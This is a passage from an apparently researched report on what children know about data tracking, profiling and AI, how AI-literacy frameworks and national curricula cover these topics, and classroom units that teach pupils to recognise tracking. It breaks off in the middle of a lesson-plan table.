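Sarikakis and Chatziefraimidou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, compare three age groups, using discussions with 116 children in Vienna in 2018 and 2019. The nine-year-olds felt uneasy about giving out personal information, though many still posted their names and pictures. They associated privacy risks with burglary and didn't know that companies collected their data, but had a vague idea that the internet "knows" everything about them. The twelve-year-olds knew that platforms tracked them and that deleting a post might not erase it, but didn't know that companies could sell their data or make money from it. The 14- to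 16-year-olds counted their location and biometric data (body measurements such as fingerprints) as personal, knew about targeted advertising, and accepted that using a platform meant giving up some privacy.

Sarikakis and Chatziefraimidou also set out what each age group can learn about AI, for example that nine-year-olds can understand that a platform remembers their choices. They projected this from discussions held years before ChatGPT came out and didn't test it, so it is better read as a proposal for teachers than as a finding.

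The Viennese results suggest that knowledge rises steadily with age, whereas Stoilova and colleagues met "knowledgeable 11-year-olds and confused 16-year-olds" and concluded that there is no "magic" age at which children understand. Both can be true, because average knowledge can rise with age while pupils in the same class still differ widely. Pupils also knew notably more at a few of the schools the LSE researchers visited, apparently because those schools taught the subject more fully. A teacher therefore can't tell what pupils know from the age of the class.

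The LSE study also found that younger children were more trusting and older ones more cynical. A sixteen-year-old who says that companies know everything may understand no more about what they record than an eleven-year-old who trusts them.

### Homemade explanations

People who use a system without knowing how it works form a folk theory, an informal explanation based on their experience. Many of the theories children described to Stoilova and colleagues make sense for dealings between people and fail only when children apply them to companies.

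| What children assume | Where it works | Why it fails with a company |
|---|---|---|
| A false name or age hides me | With a stranger who searches for my name | An advertising ID or a fingerprint of the device can single out my phone without a name |
| A private account keeps my posts private | With people I haven't accepted as followers | The platform still has the posts |
| Deleted means gone | With friends who can no longer see the post | The company may keep a copy |
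| I'm too ordinary to interest anyone | With adults who don't know me | The company makes money by comparing millions of ordinary users |
| Old or mistaken data is useless | With friends, who forget things or know better | Advertisers can profit from profiles that are wrong about most individuals |

Daily use doesn't correct these theories, because nothing visible happens when they fail. If a child gives an app a false name, for example, the app works normally, and nothing tells her that an advertising company has recognised her phone anyway.

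A feed looks like a list of what other people have posted, so when a post is missing, it seems that someone chose to hide it. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that software filtered their feeds. Some thought friends were hiding posts from them. Children can hardly be expected to understand this filtering better than adults do.

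Another popular theory, among adults as well, is that phones secretly listen to conversations. One girl in the LSE study was disturbed when a book she had been trying to find appeared on Instagram. Trackers that pass on searches could explain this, but someone who has never heard of them may well suspect the microphone. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University tested more than 17,000 Android apps and found no sign that any secretly recorded sound and sent it away. Such a test can't rule out every case, but people would still believe the theory even if it were false, because they remember the advert that matched a conversation and forget the hundreds of conversations that no advert followed.

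### What pupils think AI is

Children almost always leave data out when they explain AI. In *Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Mertala, Fagerlund and Calderon (2022) asked 195 pupils to explain in their own words what AI is and how it works, and hardly any mentioned that people use data to train it.

*Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Mertala and Fagerlund, 2023) examines the mistakes in the same answers more closely. The most common, made by 18 per cent of pupils, was to describe AI as human-like, with thoughts, feelings or a personality. Another 6 per cent thought that people install all its knowledge in advance. And 5 per cent thought AI was something people do, such as making a quick decision or pretending to know something, rather than a technology. The Finnish word for AI, *tekoäly*,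 may be partly responsible, because *äly* means intelligence but *teko* can mean either "artificial" or "an act".

The first two mistakes matter for privacy. A pupil who thinks a chatbot has feelings may trust it as she would a friend. One who thinks programmers put in all its knowledge beforehand has no reason to wonder whether the company will use her messages to train the next version.

Products encourage the theory that AI is human-like. Mertala and Fagerlund note that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, may reply that "virtual assistants have feelings too" when asked if it is a robot. The joke is harmless for an adult, but some of these pupils named Siri as their example of AI.

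Only 18 per cent of the pupils thought they knew the subject well. Mertala and Fagerlund see this as good news, because loosely held beliefs should be easier to change. That seems plausible, though the survey didn't test it. The survey also dates from spring 2021, and pupils who have used ChatGPT since then may be more confident in their theories.

A later survey in Cyprus suggests that many children still don't connect AI with their feeds. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026), in *What Do Children Think About AI?*, showed 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 pictures of eight systems and asked which were AI. Of these pupils, 199 chose the robot and 172 chose ChatGPT, but only 115 chose TikTok and 109 chose Facebook. Even these counts may overstate what the pupils understood, since 42 of them also chose a landline telephone. When the researchers asked for examples without showing pictures, just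 33 pupils named social media. Only seven of the 180 schools they invited took part, so the proportions may not hold for Cyprus as a whole. Still, a lesson about "AI" may not make pupils like these think of the app they use most.

### What they tell chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 American teenagers, aged 13 to 17, in autumn 2025. Of these, 64 per cent used chatbots, 54 per cent had used them for help with schoolwork and 12 per cent had used them for emotional support or advice. In Britain, half of 8- to 17-year-olds who go online said they used AI tools, according to Turner's account of research by the communications regulator, Ofcom.

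In a survey by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, 29 per cent of respondents aged 9 to 17 had turned to a chatbot for guidance on a "sensitive or intimate topic" (Education Week, 2026). This figure is higher, but the wording may explain much of the difference. A boy who asks a chatbot about puberty has raised an intimate topic, but he might not call the answer emotional support.

There seem to be no good figures on what children believe happens to the messages they send to chatbots. The closest evidence is a DuckDuckGo survey of AI users in general, which asked about six facts, including that human reviewers can see conversations and that chats can come up in lawsuits. CyberInsider reports that 43 per cent of respondents knew none of the six. DuckDuckGo benefits from this result because it promotes its own chatbot service as more private, and some of the facts, such as employers'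 access to work accounts, have little to do with children.

Interviews give a better idea of how people reason about this. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports that participants found a chatbot less risky to confide in than a person. "If you tell a friend, they could tell other people," one said. They wanted the chatbot to remember them between conversations, but didn't discuss what the stored information could mean for their privacy. These were adults, but they reasoned about privacy much as the children in the LSE study did, focusing on whether someone they knew might repeat what they said rather than on the company that stores the chats. Users of Character.AI could have thought the same way until the company tried to sell their conversations.

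Young people ask about the company when someone invites them to. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) examines what would make a mental-health chatbot acceptable. Participants wanted to know what data it would collect, who could see it, how long it would be kept and whether the developer would retrain the model with it. Children in the LSE study asked similar questions about their data in general. Teachers don't have to create this curiosity, though Stoilova and colleagues admit that they couldn't answer many of the questions with certainty.

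### Saying one thing and doing another

"Pretty much all kids will say they want their privacy," a boy of 13 or 14 told the LSE researchers. Many of the same children scrolled to the bottom of the terms and pressed "agree". Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do.

Part of the paradox disappears when we ask whom the child wants privacy from. A girl who hides her location from classmates on Snapchat but lets the app record it isn't contradicting herself if she was only worried about her classmates. She might change her settings if she learned what the company receives.

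Other children would know what they were agreeing to and sign up anyway. Revealing Reality's *Children's data lives, in their own words* describes how the wish for likes, views and popular apps can outweigh privacy, and points out that children often can't use a service without letting companies have their data. If Ella's class arranges everything in one group chat, she would miss invitations this week by refusing the terms, whereas any harm from accepting them is uncertain and probably years away. The fact that she joins is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't care about privacy.

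Stoilova and colleagues found that children who worried about privacy and could identify the risks were more careful about what they shared. Cautious children may learn more about risks, so the finding doesn't prove that knowledge made them careful.

### Giving up

Some children press "agree" because they see no alternative. "You can't get any further without giving your information," said another boy in the LSE study. The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term digital resignation for this attitude of wanting to control what companies know about you but believing you can't. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), they argue that it is a reasonable response to people's situation, and that companies encourage it, for example with jargon and misleading labels. Children in the LSE study questioned one such label, wondering why agreeing is called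 "consent" if they can't use the service otherwise.

Resignation is easy to confuse with indifference, since pupils who have given up on privacy and pupils who think they have "nothing to hide" both accept tracking. But they need different lessons, because facts about tracking may give indifferent pupils a reason to care, while resigned pupils already care and may take the same facts as proof that they were right to give up.

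Some evidence supports this worry. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 American adults by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58 per cent both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketers' methods were more willing to trade their data for a supermarket discount. The survey doesn't prove that knowledge caused this willingness, and it didn't include children. Stoilova and colleagues did study children, and noticed that at some point in every discussion the group recognised that it was powerless. Children who had been relaxed a few minutes earlier then quickly began talking about abductions, prison and robot uprisings.

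Research on health warnings suggests why this happens. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that frightened people try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that it doesn't matter. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen pooled the results of many experiments and found that strong warnings worked best with advice that people believed they could follow, and produced the most defensiveness without it. Most of these experiments concerned health, so it is an assumption that data lessons work the same way.

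Accurate lessons can discourage pupils. If a teacher shows a class the long list of companies on a game's consent screen, adds that pressing "refuse" may not help much, and explains that a service can guess what pupils won't tell it, a twelve-year-old might reasonably conclude that there is no point in trying. The LSE review found that media literacy education works best when adolescents can use what they learn to make real decisions. For example, pupils could clear their viewing history and watch how their feed changes. But when pupils have no such choice, inventing one to encourage them teaches another false theory, no better than the belief that a made-up name will hide them.

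## What do official curricula and frameworks ask pupils to learn?

Pupils in the LSE study seemed to know more about their data where their schools taught the subject more fully. What schools teach depends partly on official curricula and frameworks. A national curriculum lists what state schools are expected to cover, while a framework is advice that governments, textbook publishers and teachers can adapt or ignore.

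Teachers with little time tend to plan from the exact wording of these documents. If a curriculum lists "online privacy", a lesson on strong passwords will satisfy it, and a pupil like Ella may leave school without learning that an app recorded how long she paused on the pony video. A requirement to teach about inferred data would be much harder to meet with that lesson.

### Three frameworks and a curriculum

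The *Personal Data Protection Competency Framework for School Students* is an early international model, written by privacy regulators before most schools taught anything about AI. Data protection commissioners from around the world adopted it at a conference in Marrakesh in October 2016. Its nine areas include what counts as personal data, how online services make money and how pupils can use their legal rights. Few people outside data protection know the framework, perhaps because the commissioners had no power over what schools taught.

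UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, launched AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in September 2024. UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers* lists four dimensions for students: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Each dimension has one competency at each of three levels (understand, apply and create), for a total of 12 competencies.

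The European Commission and the OECD presented the final version of their framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, on 18 June 2026. It has four domains. Pupils "engage" with AI when they recognise and judge it in daily life, "create" with it when they use it for their own ideas, and "manage" it when they decide which tasks to hand over to it. They "shape" AI when they examine AI systems and propose improvements.

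Published sources give different numbers of competences for this framework. The final text, which the interactive AILit Framework reproduces online, has 19, with seven for engage and four for each of the other domains. The European Commission also gives 19. *AILit Framework* (Romano, 2026), a page on an EU portal, gives 22 and calls the last domain "designing AI". Both details match the May 2025 draft, so the page seems to describe that draft, although it is dated the day after the final version came out.

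England's computing curriculum, which schools have taught since 2014, is a useful comparison because it is law rather than advice. It stays in force while the government consults on a replacement. The table covers what pupils should know or do under each document, but not introductions or advice to teachers.

| Document | Data collection | Profiling | Influence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection commissioners (2016) | Yes, in detail | Yes, as the user profiles that help to pay for free services | Mainly as advertising |
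| UNESCO (2024) | Yes, as something that needs the pupil's consent | No | Indirectly, as a risk to human agency |
| European Commission and OECD (2026) | Yes, but briefly | No, though pupils learn that AI makes predictions from data about a user | Yes, explicitly |
| England's computing curriculum (2014) | No, only the protection of "online identity and privacy" | No | No |

The oldest framework is the strongest on data and profiling, and the newest is the strongest on influence, so a school that wanted good coverage of all three would have to combine them. The difference is partly due to who wrote them. Privacy regulators routinely deal with companies' records, while specialists in AI education tend to start from what a machine produces.

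### How the documents treat data collection

In the Commission and OECD framework, the competence closest to Ella's situation concerns recommendations. At the basic level, pupils learn that AI systems may use a person's data to recommend things or make predictions. This doesn't cover how the service got the data, so a pupil could reasonably assume that it came from a form she had filled in.

The AILit Framework includes a statement that AI systems can gather data while people use them, but only as background knowledge for one competence, getting useful feedback from a chatbot. The expectations for that competence cover writing better prompts and comparing the chatbot's ideas with one's own, but not what data the chatbot's maker keeps. A teacher who planned lessons from these expectations would probably never notice the statement.

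The framework has separate competences for AI's use of energy and natural resources and for intellectual property, but not for the data that AI systems collect from pupils. Privacy comes up most clearly in one of the framework's 57 examples, of which there are three for each competence. In this classroom example, pupils consider a tool that uses someone's browsing history to advertise discounts, and weigh the savings against the risk to their privacy.

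UNESCO's framework includes a competency on safe and responsible use, which expects students to make sure that others collect, share and delete their data only with their informed consent. The principle is reasonable, but pupils can't put it into practice when a service won't work unless they agree, so meeting this expectation depends largely on the companies.

In England's current computing curriculum, pupils aged 11 to 14 learn to use technology safely, "including protecting their online identity and privacy". Schools can read this as the familiar advice about strangers and passwords. Where the curriculum mentions collecting data, it refers to pupils collecting and analysing data themselves.

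### How they treat profiling

Only the 2016 framework mentions profiling by name. It places the subject under the economics of the internet, where pupils learn that companies build user profiles to fund services that seem free. This placement is sensible because the business model explains why a company would record even a forty-second pause.

The word "profiling" doesn't appear in the 19 competences of the Commission and OECD framework or in their classroom examples. Pupils do learn about predictions, but the examples involve films, songs and news, where a wrong prediction does little harm. A pupil who had learned only this would have no reason to suspect that similar methods could give her a dropout score, as in Wisconsin, or help to put her on a sheriff's list, as in Pasco County.

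The framework's introduction warns teachers, but not pupils, about this kind of prediction. According to the German edition, OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), predictive systems often influence decisions about learners, so teachers must interpret the predictions carefully and question whether they are fair. The framework could easily have asked pupils to learn this too, since they know whether a prediction about them is wrong but can't object to it if they don't know it exists.

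In one basic-level activity, pupils list kinds of data that someone could collect about a person, such as height or favourite colour, and use what they know of each other to work out what the data leaves out. The framework uses the activity to introduce bias, but a teacher could easily extend it to profiles.

### How they treat influence

The Commission and OECD framework is strongest on influence. At the intermediate level, pupils compare the opening pages that social media platforms choose for different people and discuss how the pages affect them. At the advanced level, they analyse how AI may shape people's beliefs and behaviour. In the example, they look at screenshots of chatbots and apps and discuss whether "streak" counts, characters' names and overly agreeable replies might be there to increase engagement.

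These examples fit the evidence well, since the stronger experiments concern design features and flattering chatbots. The evidence is weaker for another advanced example, in which pupils study how recommender systems have affected public understanding of an issue and then discuss how this might affect people's votes. The experiments with Facebook, Instagram and X feeds gave mixed results on political attitudes, so a teacher should present this as an open question, although the framework doesn't describe it as one.

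The timing of the levels is also a problem. Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a post introducing the final framework, that the levels describe progress across primary and secondary school. Lessons on persuasive chatbots and streaks are at the advanced level, so many pupils will probably reach them in their mid-teens. Yet many children have social media accounts long before that, and Orben and colleagues found that heavy use was linked to later dissatisfaction in girls mainly between the ages of 11 and 13.

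UNESCO addresses influence through "human agency", and expects students to recognise that the decisions of AI's creators affect people's lives and rights. This is broad enough to support a lesson on either persuasive design or self-driving cars.

### The PISA test in 2029

None of these frameworks is binding, and the German edition of the OECD and European Union framework states this explicitly. But that framework contributes to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which gives it a route into schools that the commissioners' framework never had.

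Each round of PISA tests reading, mathematics and science, plus an "innovative domain" that changes each time. In 2029 this domain will be media and AI literacy, which PISA has not tested before, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The PISA Governing Board, on which the participating governments sit, approved the framework for the OECD in April 2026.

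Governments take these comparisons seriously. Germany's poor results in the first round, published in 2001, led to years of school reform. A country that does badly on AI literacy may well rewrite its curriculum, and the Commission and OECD framework would be the obvious text to copy.

However, a competence on the list of 19 may never be tested, because the OECD writes a separate assessment framework that determines what the questions measure. Some competences are also much easier to test than others. Examiners can readily check whether a pupil spots a false claim in a chatbot's answer. It is harder to check whether she understands what a feed has inferred about her, because an ordinary written test doesn't include a feed that has tracked her behaviour. The OECD plans to use simulated online environments, which could help if pupils' own clicks changed what they saw. The test results are unlikely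 to appear before 2030, since PISA usually takes more than a year to publish them.

### England's draft curriculum

England's government published a draft of a new national curriculum on 30 November 2026. According to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), the consultation closes on 7 February 2027, the final version should follow in summer 2027, and schools would start teaching it in September 2028. By then, a pupil who is twelve now will be about fourteen and will have finished or nearly finished the years when most schools teach computing to all pupils.

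The Department for Education's press release *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) describes a curriculum in which pupils would practise spotting misinformation, understand bias, and recognise how algorithms and AI-generated content "shape the information they encounter". Pupils would start with misleading content in primary school and go on to bias in secondary school. They would learn this in English, computing and citizenship, and citizenship would become compulsory from primary school.

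All of this concerns what reaches the pupil. The press release doesn't mention what leaves her phone, though it would be unfair to judge a whole curriculum by a press release. Woollacott (2026), in *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, expected lessons on digital security and online privacy too. (The headline is misleading, since the government proposes a broader computing GCSE that includes AI, not a GCSE in AI. GCSEs are the exams that English pupils usually take at 16.)

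Recognising that an algorithm chose a story is a real advance on the fake-news checklist. But pupils also need to know that the choice was based partly on data collected about them, such as where they paused while scrolling.

The draft also changes the balance of computing as a subject. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, has a role in the revision. Its *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* explains that an independent review had found the existing curriculum too narrow and called for more digital literacy and awareness of AI and data. Shahneila Saeed, head of education at the games industry's trade body Ukie, writes in *The Playful Classroom* (2026) that digital literacy and creative making now have a strand of their own beside programming, algorithms and systems, and that the draft GCSE has core content and extended study options, including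 digital creativity and data science.

Saeed is enthusiastic about the draft, mostly because it gives more room to creativity, which the games industry needs. But a strand that joins digital literacy to creative making could end up mainly about making things, especially if teachers enjoy teaching that more. The new GCSE would also reach only some pupils. By Saeed's figures, two thirds of schools offer the present GCSE in computer science, and only about 5 per cent of the girls who took GCSEs last year took it. If the final curriculum explained profiling only in an optional part of the new GCSE, hardly any girls would learn about it unless the course proved far more popular than the present one.

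Some of the missing content has appeared elsewhere in England's official guidance. Under the 2019 statutory guidance on relationships and health education, which a revised version replaced in September 2026, secondary pupils were to learn how data is "generated, collected, shared and used online", and how companies target advertising and information at them. Optional guidance from 2019, *Teaching online safety in school*, covers the harvesting of personal data and "persuasive design". So in 2019 the official wording on data was better for relationships and health lessons than for computing lessons. A teacher who covers data collection in relationships and health lessons may also be covering consent, drugs and first aid, and may know little about how tracking works. The computing teacher who could explain it has no instruction to do so.

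The Department for Education's *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026) keeps computing, citizenship and relationships education as separate subjects. This could work if the three divided the topic, with computing explaining how a profile is built, citizenship covering the law, and relationships education covering how it feels when an app makes it hard to leave. Without a plan, each teacher can assume that someone else is teaching it.

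### Finland, China and the United Arab Emirates

Finland went furthest in spreading the subject across the timetable. Its 2014 national core curriculum has no separate computing subject for pupils aged 7 to 16. Every teacher is supposed to develop pupils' digital competence and "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce texts in many forms. Pupils learn programming mostly in mathematics and crafts. The curriculum covers responsible and safe use of technology, but it predates current concern about AI and profiling.

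This leaves teachers a lot of freedom, which has probably made it easier for University of Eastern Finland researchers to try out new lessons in ordinary schools. It also means that what pupils learn depends heavily on their teacher, and the national survey that Valtonen and colleagues cite suggests that most Finnish teachers were poorly prepared.

China's 2022 standards for compulsory schooling made information technology a separate subject, with strands on data, algorithms, information security and AI. Schools in Beijing have had to give at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since autumn 2025. National guidance from the same year bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own, a stricter rule than any in the international frameworks.

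Fixed teaching hours make lessons more likely to take place, but they don't determine whether pupils learn to question who is watching them. The Chinese state monitors its citizens extensively, and its curriculum is unlikely to encourage fourteen-year-olds to criticise this. The Commission and OECD framework has a similar but smaller gap. None of its competences specifically concerns the software that pupils' own schools use to monitor or score them, although this is the surveillance they are least able to avoid.

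The United Arab Emirates made AI a subject in all state schools, from kindergarten to the final year, in autumn 2025. The course covers seven areas, including data and algorithms, ethical awareness, and policy. The education ministry put the lessons inside an existing computing course to avoid lengthening the school day, and assigned about 1,000 teachers to them. Starting this way was quicker than waiting for every teacher to learn the subject, but a few months' preparation can't have made all of them experts.

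### Could the frameworks open schools to data extraction?

In Education International's *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), education researchers Susan Robertson and Michele Martini examine UNESCO's two frameworks and the one from the Commission and OECD. They ask whether such frameworks serve pupils and teachers by putting safeguards in place, or mainly promote more use of AI, which would "feed the machine with more and more data traces". The question matters to them because international organisations have considerable power over national policy, and they cite the link to PISA as an example.

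Suppose a ministry adopts the framework and schools respond by giving every pupil a chatbot account. Thousands of children would then type essays, questions and perhaps their troubles into a company's system, in lessons meant to make them more careful with AI. They couldn't easily refuse schoolwork, and the company would gain training data and future customers even if every teacher had good intentions.

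Some facts about the Commission and OECD framework support the suspicion that companies influenced it. CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly called Code.org, managed the project and took part in the research and drafting. Its major donors have included the technology companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An employee of the computer maker Lenovo sat on the expert group until March 2025. The introduction relies on a survey by Google and the youth agency Livity to show how many teenagers already use AI. In that survey, 88 per cent of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools several times a week. None of this proves that companies shaped the competences, and most of the experts came from universities, public bodies and non-profits.

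The framework's supporters have a reasonable defence. Rowe reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, and that the final version includes offline and low-tech activities so that schools can teach it without direct access to AI tools. The framework also asks pupils to learn when not to use AI and to recognise that refusing can be a responsible choice. Its introduction distinguishes AI literacy from the ability to operate AI tools, and warns that using the tools doesn't by itself produce the knowledge the framework describes.

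The classroom examples mostly support this. Only about seven of the 57 clearly require pupils to use or build an AI system themselves, for example by generating images or planning a publicity campaign. In most of the others, pupils discuss screenshots, case studies or output that the teacher provides. A school could teach the whole "engage" domain without opening any new accounts.

The criticism is stronger for choosing tools. In the "manage" domain, pupils at the advanced level decide whether AI suits a task by considering the task's complexity, how much human judgement it needs and the ethical implications. They also consider efficiency, transparency and the quality of the available data. They are not expected to find out what the tool records about them, and respect for privacy appears only in a background statement about responsible AI. A pupil could therefore follow the framework and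 choose a suitable tool for her essay without considering where the essay is sent.

The text gives schools little reason to collect more data, but it also does little to stop them. This matters because many teachers use apps that their schools haven't approved. Education International, which published the essay, is a federation of teachers' unions and has its own reasons to be wary of AI in schools, but its members' experience is relevant here. Adding an expectation that pupils and teachers check what a tool collects before they use it would address much of the objection.

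### Who would teach it, and when?

In 2022, UNESCO found that only 15 countries had put AI into their school curricula and only seven had an AI framework or training programme for teachers. More governments have acted since, but the number of pupils using AI has grown much faster than the number of teachers trained in it.

Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!* reports that about one in three teachers in the OECD's 2024 TALIS survey used AI in their work. Of those who had not used it, three in four lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it, which is roughly half of all teachers. Both figures concern teaching *with* AI, for example using it to plan a lesson. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot may still be unable to explain how a feed infers that someone is lonely. Probably fewer teachers can explain this than can teach with AI, but nobody seems to have measured how many can.

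England can't rely on specialist computing teachers to fill the gap. In both 2023 and 2024, it recruited little more than a third of its target number of computing trainees. Teachers of other subjects already teach many computing lessons, and the draft curriculum would also add digital and media literacy to English and citizenship.

Schools also have little time to teach these topics. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a charity that promotes computing education, notes that all pupils in England study computing until the age of 14 and may then drop it. It found that many students and teachers felt constrained by too much content, and advised the government not to concentrate on adding more. At one English school, for example, pupils aged 11 to 14 have two computing lessons a fortnight, according to its *Computing Curriculum Booklet 2025 2026* (2025). In the first term, they study digital footprints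 alongside passwords, communication tools, graphic design, spreadsheets, word processors and presentation software.

A school that teaches two computing lessons a fortnight has about 38 a year. Spending one lesson on each of the 19 competences in the Commission and OECD framework would take half of them, and few pupils would remember much from a single lesson on each. The framework recommends using existing subjects instead of adding a new one. A mathematics class can check a chatbot's solution, and a history class can compare a chatbot's accounts of an event with primary sources. This works well for teaching pupils to judge AI's output, because the subject teacher knows the right answer. It is less suited to teaching about data collection, since mathematics and history teachers have no particular reason to know what an advertising ID is.

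A short course of three lessons on data traces, inferred data and profiling would take much less time, about 8 per cent of that school's computing time for one year. Even the school in the booklet could probably make time for this, for instance by spending less of the first term on presentation software. Finding a teacher who can answer the pupils' questions would be harder, since even the LSE researchers struggled to answer many of them.

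## How do lessons teach pupils to recognise and resist tracking and influence?

Teachers cannot show a class the inner workings of a real feed. *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education* (2026), a review of 84 studies, sorts classroom activities by whether the system follows written rules or patterns in data, and by whether learners can see how it works. A feed follows patterns in data, and how it works is hard to see. Most lessons therefore replace it with something easier to inspect, such as a stranger's phone records, a simulated app or a drawing on paper.

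Lessons can teach pupils to recognise tracking and influence, to resist them, or both. Recognising means noticing that an app is recording or steering someone, and being able to explain roughly how. Resisting means doing something about it, from changing a setting to campaigning for a law. Pupils can learn either without the other. For example, a pupil might turn off an app's access to her location because her father told her to, without knowing what the app did with that information.

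### Tracing one's own data

The quickest activity is an audit of app permissions. Pupils open a phone's privacy settings, list the apps that can use its location, microphone, camera or contacts, and discuss whether each app needs them. A map app needs the location, for example, but a torch app doesn't need the contacts. An iPhone can also keep an App Privacy Report, which shows when apps used these permissions in the past week and which internet domains they contacted. If someone switches the report on a few days before the lesson, pupils can see some of the traffic that researchers intercept and study.

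A permissions audit lets pupils act on what they find by changing the settings on the spot. But it covers only the data that an app needs the phone's permission to collect. A video app needs no permission to record how long a child watches a pony video, so a pupil who has switched off every permission may wrongly conclude that the app now records nothing.

A downloaded data file comes closer to these traces. Large platforms let users request a copy of their data, which may list the videos an account has watched, with dates and times. The file is less likely to show what the company has inferred from that list. Many platforms also bar children under 13, so a teacher can't reasonably ask twelve-year-olds to bring in their files. With older pupils, a viewing history could reveal an illness or a crush to classmates.

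A group at Paderborn University in Germany avoids this problem by giving pupils a stranger's data. *The Data Awareness Framework as part of Data Literacies in K-12 Education* (Höper and Schulte, 2023) describes a unit of four to six 45-minute lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. It starts with a video about mobile phone networks. Pupils then use a puzzle as a model of a network, act out a call between two phones, and work out how the network identifies the mast nearest to the person receiving the call. They learn that the network has to record locations for calls to work.

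In the second part, groups examine real, publicly available location records. A web application plots the records on a map and lets pupils filter them by time. If they select only records from between two and four in the morning, the points cluster where the phone's owner probably lives. Pupils then look for other personal details and build a profile, which the researchers call a "digital doppelgänger". In the third part, groups of three choose another app that uses location, work out what it collects and why, and discuss with the class whether users have any choice about it.

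The second part works well because the pupils make the inferences themselves. A twelve-year-old who has just found a stranger's home on a map can easily see that a company could do the same.

Höper and Schulte tested the unit in seven classes at three schools, and 123 pupils completed a questionnaire before and after it. The questions were about a messaging app, which the lessons had not covered. The number of pupils who could name data that the app collects without the user entering it, such as the time of a message, rose from 47 to 83 (38 to 67 per cent). The number who mentioned a hidden use of the data beyond running the service, such as profiling or personalised advertising, fell slightly, from 66 to 61.

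There is less evidence that pupils learned to resist tracking. Their agreement that they tried to limit the data collected about them rose only from 2.96 to 3.09 on a four-point scale, which could easily be chance. Their scores for thinking about data collection also rose, but the scores aren't directly comparable because pupils reported whether they thought about it in the first questionnaire and whether they planned to do so more often in the second. Teachers reported that some pupils checked their phones and changed their privacy settings, but nobody counted how many did. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the first questionnaire itself made pupils more alert.

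The Paderborn group's unit for 15- and 16-year-olds takes six to eight lessons and is about film recommendations. *Learning an Explanatory Model of Data-Driven Technologies can Lead to Empowered Behavior* (Höper, Schulte and Mühling, 2024) describes its four phases. Pupils first guess how a streaming service might choose films for them. They then work through a prepared computer notebook (a document containing code they can run) that recommends films by finding real people with similar ratings. Next, they hold a panel discussion about an imaginary paywall that the service adjusts to each viewer's predicted tastes. Finally, they analyse an app they use themselves.

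The 93 pupils in Germany and Switzerland showed a similar pattern. The number who could name data traces or inferred data rose from 18 to 40. Höper and colleagues rank an accurate account of what the app visibly does above a vague mention of advertising, so they also report that pupils understood the purposes of data collection better. That is a fair way to mark a computing test, but the number of pupils who mentioned any hidden purpose fell from 54 to 43, and a pupil who has stopped mentioning advertising doesn't seem better prepared to resist it.

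The researchers also asked what advice pupils would give a friend who was installing apps on a new phone. Before the unit, 17 pupils suggested an action, such as blocking trackers or hiding an email address, and 26 did so afterwards. The number who had no ideas or said that nothing could be done hardly changed, from 23 to 20. Pupils also rated how likely they were to check what data their next app would collect, on a scale from 1 ("certainly not") to 7. The average rose from 2.8 to 3.3, still below the midpoint of 4. Their interest in the subject did not increase significantly.

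This study had no comparison group either, and advice to a friend is only a rough guide to what pupils do themselves. But the lessons included no instructions about what to do, so the nine extra pupils who suggested an action presumably worked it out from what they had learned.

Höper's doctoral thesis, *Entwicklung und Evaluation des Konzepts Datenbewusstsein für informatische Bildung* (2025), combines three rounds of this research. Its aim is for pupils to have what Höper calls a "Halt-Stopp-Moment", in which they pause while using an app and ask what is happening to their data. Höper concludes that pupils understand the explanation they are taught, find it relevant to their own lives, and can become better able to act. A classroom questionnaire can't show whether pupils pause when they use apps outside school, where nothing prompts them to.

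### Simulated feeds

Phone records show pupils what someone can infer from data, but they don't show a feed changing in response, so some teachers use a simulation for that.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI and Social Media (8-12)*, a unit last updated in September 2025, has three lessons that the charity developed with Digital Moment. In the first, described in *Exploring Social Media*, pupils interact with a simulated feed, look for patterns in it, and explain how social media systems collect and use data. They finish with an "exit ticket", a short task to check their understanding.

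The second lesson is about engagement bait, meaning posts written to provoke a reaction, such as "Tag a friend who is always late". Pupils consider how a designer could use people's data to keep them engaged. The third lesson looks at how individual posts attract attention. The order is sensible because pupils see that their clicks change the feed before they consider who gains from those clicks. Thinking like a designer may also teach them more than a list of tricks would, since they have to work out why a trick succeeds.

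A simulation lets a class repeat an experiment. Half the pupils can like every dog picture while the other half scroll past, and then they can compare feeds. This is hard to do fairly with real accounts because they already have a history. But the result shows only how the simulator works, and the exercise doesn't reproduce how hard it can be to stop scrolling a real feed. There appears to be no published evaluation of the Foundation's unit, so people outside the Foundation can't tell how much pupils learn from the three lessons.

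The Czech programme AI for Children fits the subject into a single 45-minute lesson for ages 13 to 18. Nečasová, in *Recommendation Systems on Social Media*, gives a plan detailed enough for a teacher with no background in the subject:

| Minutes | What pupils do |
|---|---|
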